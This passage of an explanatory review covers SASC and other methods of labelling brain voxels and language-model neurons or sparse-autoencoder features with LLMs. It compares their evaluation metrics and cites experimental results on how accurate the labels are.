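The team then looked for regions that nobody had described. They divided the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, into a grid of small patches, kept the stable ones, and tested a label for each. S01 could not return to the lab for this experiment. In S02, 47 of the 73 patches responded significantly (64%), but in S03 only 21 of 128 did (16%). Patches for recognition, time, dialogue and measurements appeared in similar places in both people, which is the best evidence that they are not peculiar to one brain. Because the researchers drew the grid, a patch's response to clock times shows that the cortex there is sensitive to them, but not that the patch's edges mark a distinct region.

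The language network is a set of brain regions that respond to language of all kinds, and some neuroscientists think they all do the same job. Antonello and colleagues tested five of these regions in two people, looking for stories that would raise each region's response above the average of the others, and found none. The five regions' responses to the various labels were also more alike than those of at least 94% of random pairs of regions of similar size. These results support the idea that the regions share a function, but only as far as short themes can show. Paragraphs about food and travel would make it hard to find a difference in, say, how the regions handle grammar.

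### Voxels with more than one theme

SASC gives each voxel one short label, which is not enough for many voxels. To measure how often one label is not enough, Antonello and colleagues used a method from *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025). LLMs answer 606 yes-or-no questions about every run of ten words in the stories, such as whether it mentions time. A linear model then predicts each voxel's response from the answers.

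If a voxel had only one theme, the best single question should predict its responses nearly as well as many questions together. Antonello and colleagues found that models built on one question reached an average correlation of 0.056 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.104 for the full model. The full model did better for 79% of voxels. The researchers take this as evidence that many voxels are polysemantic.

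The gap probably overstates the problem. Extra questions would also improve predictions for a voxel with a single theme if none of the 606 questions captured that theme exactly, or if the voxel's response rose gradually while the questions allowed only yes or no answers. Two questions can improve a prediction even when their themes overlap, such as whether the text mentions a location and whether it describes a journey.

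The team also tested polysemantic voxels. They wrote each story for eight voxels, each with two candidate labels. For subject S02, both labels came from SASC, which had found two distinct themes when summarizing the voxel's top n-grams. For subject S03, the labels came from two different encoding models of the same voxel. In both subjects, a voxel's response usually rose for only one of its two labels.

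Antonello and colleagues blame SASC's reliance on the top n-grams, since a voxel's strongest theme can fill the whole list. In that case, a second label drawn from the list is likely to be a poor summary of the first theme's phrases rather than a real second theme. They suggest summarizing a wider range of n-grams. Some of these voxels may instead have had only one theme. In S03, when two encoding models disagree on a voxel's label, the stability results suggest that at least one of them is likely to be wrong. The experiment can't distinguish a voxel with two themes from a voxel with one theme and one bad label.

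Antonello and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about part of what a voxel does. A new scan can confirm or refute it, so even a label that fails in the scanner is a useful result. They also warn that another encoding model might yield a different label that is just as valid.

Using many questions at once is one way to avoid relying on a single label. Singh, Antonello and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.097 with 35 of the 606 questions, and report that this model beat LLaMA-based encoding models by 12% on average. They also compared the model's maps of the cortex with S02's responses to stories written for each question. The two agreed in direction for 33 of the 35 questions, though the average correlation was only 0.16 overall and 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best.

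An expert reviewer of that paper in *Open reviews* (2026) notes that the advantage over LLaMA doesn't hold in every participant, and asks whether short verbal descriptions are the right kind of explanation. Some voxels will respond when a story describes a journey, but the word "journey" may not help anyone understand what those voxels are doing. The reviewer's main argument is that the 35 answers are one set of coordinates for describing a text. Researchers could rotate them into 35 different mixtures that predict brain responses equally well but give every voxel different weights. The original questions are easier to read than the mixtures, but the predictions don't show that the brain uses them.

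## SASC compared with automated neuron labelling

On May 9, 2023, eight days before the SASC paper first appeared, OpenAI published another way to label neurons automatically. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Much of the later work on labelling neurons builds on their method.

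### Predicting activations from a label

Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most, as Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). GPT-4 was given passages from this set, with the neuron's activation next to every token, and proposed a label. Using only the label, a simulator (also GPT-4) then predicted the neuron's activation at every token in some other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron and 0 if the two are unrelated.

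Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activation worth predicting. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on "top-and-random" samples, which combine five passages that activate the neuron strongly with five chosen at random.

| | SASC | Bills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Response needed | one number per text | one activation per token |
| What the LLM reads before writing a label | 30 short phrases, without the module's responses | longer passages, with an activation next to each token |
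| Text used for scoring | new text written for each label | existing passages |
| Score | difference between two mean responses, in σ_f | correlation of predicted and real activations |
| Highest possible score | no fixed limit | 1 |

SASC can label voxels because it needs only one number per text. An encoding model predicts one scanner reading every two seconds, and a speaker says several words in that time, so automated neuron labelling would have no activation for each word to show GPT-4 or to predict.

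SASC gives its helper LLM less detail than automated neuron labelling gives GPT-4. For example, a neuron might activate on "stop" when it follows "don't". GPT-4 would receive the high activation on "stop" and could check the preceding words for the cause. SASC's helper LLM would receive phrases such as "don't stop now" with no indication of which word mattered.

The two scores also catch different mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The simulator goes wrong only on passages that contain "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the faulty label will nearly always get a perfect score. SASC would probably catch this mistake, because about half of the phrases its helper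 wrote for the label would mention 2001. The neuron would not activate on those phrases, which would halve the score.

Simulation is better at detecting an incomplete label. If a neuron responds to both legal terms and bird names but its label mentions only the law, the simulator will predict no activation on passages about birds, some of which are probably among the top passages. SASC tests the label on new text only about the law, so the test does not reveal the neuron's response to bird names.

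### Most of OpenAI's labels scored poorly

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of its labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were also worse than human ones, and the method worked worse on larger models.

Part of the problem may be that single neurons are hard to describe. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, neurons had an average top-and-random score of only 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched the same layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well, and these averaged 0.718. Some of the gain may not reflect better labels, because they had adjusted the directions to raise this score. The gain is still large, and it fits Singh and colleagues' decision to label BERT's transformer factors instead of its neurons.

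### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework. It classes SASC's score as a close variant of mean activation difference (MAD), the average activation on inputs where a concept is present minus the average where it is absent. SASC differs mainly in dividing by σ_f.

A score based on a difference of averages drops when a label is too broad but not when it is too narrow. Suppose a module returns 1 for any sentence about cooking and 0 for anything else. Ten sentences written for the label "cooking" average 1 and ten unrelated sentences average 0, so the label scores 1. "Cooking vegetables" also scores 1, because every sentence about cooking vegetables is about cooking, even though the label leaves out bread, soup and roast chicken. If four of the ten sentences written for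 "household tasks" are about cooking and the rest are about laundry and sweeping, that label scores 0.4.

With a real module, SASC can score a narrow label higher than a broad one. If the module returned 1.2 for text about cooking vegetables and 0.9 for text about all other cooking, "cooking vegetables" would score higher than "cooking".

The lower score for a broad label helps only if another candidate is better. If "household tasks" were the best of the five, SASC would return it with a positive score, much as it returned "language" for the "ungrammatical" module. You couldn't detect the mistake from the size of the score either, because a poor label for a rare topic can outscore a perfect label for a common one. Scores are in units of σ_f, which depends on how often the module responds. If half of the n-grams in the corpus are about cooking, σ_f is 0.5 and a perfect label scores 2σ_f.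 If only 2% are, σ_f is 0.14 and "household tasks" scores 2.9σ_f.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested on a large scale whether metrics detect both kinds of mistake. They started with inputs marked for whether they contain the concept that a neuron responds to. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they removed half of the marks at random (the missing labels test). To imitate one that is too broad, they marked extra inputs at random until there were twice as many marks (the extra labels test). A metric passed a test if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

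| Metric | Too narrow, real neurons | Too narrow, simulated | Too broad, real neurons | Too broad, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 59.8% | 60.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% |

MAD fails the missing labels test by about 30 percentage points, and the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron returns 1 for the one input in 1,000 that is labelled with a concept, and 0 for the rest. Removing half of the labels leaves the average over labelled inputs at 1 and raises the average over unlabelled inputs from 0 to only 0.0005. MAD therefore drops from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a change for the test to count.

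Correlation on top-and-random samples, which Bills and colleagues used, mostly has the opposite fault of rewarding labels that are too broad. Half of the sample is the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and a broad label fits those well. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, points out that for the neuron that activates on "stop" after "don't", a simulator given only the label "stop" can predict an activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

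Five metrics passed both tests:

- correlation on an ordinary sample
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but without first subtracting the averages
- F1, which combines precision (how many of the inputs that fit the label activate the neuron) and recall (how many of the activating inputs fit the label)
- intersection over union, the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either
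- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions. Correlation scored 0.88, MAD 0.70 and top-and-random correlation 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

In SASC's defense, these tests examined the metric on labelled data with randomly altered marks, not SASC as a whole. SASC's first step makes narrow labels less likely, because a helper given 30 varied phrases about bread, soup and vegetables will probably not answer "cooking vegetables". Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that ignoring missing marks is useful when an LLM writes the test text. The comparison text may include a few unmarked sentences about cooking, and these shouldn't lower a correct label's score much.

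They still advise against relying on such a score alone. If the helper does propose a narrow label, SASC's scoring step will not penalize it. As one remedy, they suggest measuring precision on newly written text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into an F1 score.

### What drives a neuron and what the neuron does

Huang and colleagues had already used this combination in 2023 to check OpenAI's most confident labels. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, and the team searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. The labels averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

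The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. The labels also did far better than labels paired with neurons at random, which had an F1 of zero. But an error rate this high among the best 0.6% of labels means that a high simulation score doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their labels imply. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". A researcher runs the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, copies the activations of the supposed "year" neurons into the 2023 run, and checks whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001. If it does, the model was using those neurons to track the year.

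Except on tasks involving numbers, groups of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as groups chosen at random. Neurons that the team chose by correlating activations directly with the relevant words had much more effect, so useful neurons existed but choosing by label had missed them. However, the team found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behavior, so labelling neurons one at a time may be part of the problem.

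Text that activates a neuron shows what the neuron detects, but not how the rest of the network uses the signal. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Later layers could use its signal to capitalize the next word or to help count sentences. "Periods" would be a correct label in either case, and SASC would give it a high score.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance but makes the model write about war when turned up. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

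They tested how well labels described both a feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, an LLM wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This is SASC's comparison with a pass-or-fail result. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model was writing and asked a second LLM to pick the resulting text out of three sets, using only the label. Labels based on activating text usually did better on the input test, while labels based on the words a feature makes more likely did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

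SASC cannot run an output test because it treats each module as a black box and so cannot change a neuron inside a working network. The scanner experiments have the same limit. They can show that a paragraph about food raises a voxel's response, but not what the rest of the brain does with that response.

### Labelling methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. Like the dictionary learning behind BERT's transformer factors, an SAE represents a model's internal vectors as weighted sums of directions, but it uses a small network to compute all the weights in one pass. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation.

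LLMs still summarize activating text, as in SASC's first step, but they usually read whole passages instead of isolated trigrams, and not only the passages with the strongest activations. For example, the labelling procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. Two LLMs write labels, and each tests the other's label by using it to predict whether the feature will activate on new passages. Some of these passages activate a similar feature but not the labelled one, which helps expose labels that are too broad.

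Predicting activations is still the most common way to score a label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list 11 studies that correlate predicted with real activations and only two that use mean activation difference. Their tables of labelling methods and evaluations don't include SASC. Feldhus and Kopf call for more tests of whether features affect a model's output as their labels imply.

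But later work still uses SASC's idea of writing new text to test a label. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) call this test "clarity" and use it as one of four measures. The others check whether existing text that fits the label activates the feature strongly, whether other text does too, and whether changing the feature changes what the model writes. In one example, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Existing passages seemed to support the label, but new sentences about belts did not activate the feature. For comparison, Puri and colleagues take unrelated text from an existing dataset, because an LLM told to avoid a topic may write unnatural text. Singh and colleagues had suggested the same change to SASC.

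In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) handle polysemantic features by sorting 1,000 strongly activating passages into five groups and labelling each group separately. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had called possibly monosemantic (having a single meaning) received labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. They score labels with a version of MAD measured in standard deviations, much like SASC's score.

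They also tested neurons with labels that belonged to other neurons, a check that the SASC paper lacks. The average score of the best of five labels fell from 2.98 to 1.35 standard deviations. These figures come from different modules and vary widely between neurons, so they don't set a threshold for SASC. But they suggest that picking the best of several labels can produce a score above 1 even when the labels are wrong.

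*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the scoring step most similar to SASC's. It uses a model to propose several labels for a feature and an LLM to write texts that fit each label, then ranks the labels by the feature's activation on those texts. It then uses the better and worse labels to train the model that proposed them. However, it scores each label only by the highest activation that any of its texts produces. In the cooking example, "household tasks" would score 1, the same as "cooking", because one sentence about cooking among its texts is enough.

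A different test checks whether a label matches a feature's effect on the model's output. On that test, the trained model's labels still scored higher than all the others in five of the six layers examined.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to label features without example texts. They add a feature's direction to an LLM's internal activations while the LLM reads a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the feature's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, after an LLM has filtered out the weaker ones.

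On features that it hadn't seen in training, their best model agreed with the catalogue's label 52.3% of the time. Without that training, the same LLM agreed less than 3% of the time. The trained model agreed 56.1% of the time on a set with stricter quality filtering, and 80.5% on a smaller strict set drawn from features that the SAE's training prioritizes.

Agreement with the catalogue doesn't prove that a label is correct, because LLMs wrote the catalogue's labels from top-activating text. For one feature that responds to the word "lively", the catalogue's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", while the trained model wrote "lively atmosphere", which is closer. The method also needs access to a model's internal activations, so unlike SASC it cannot label a module available only as a black box.
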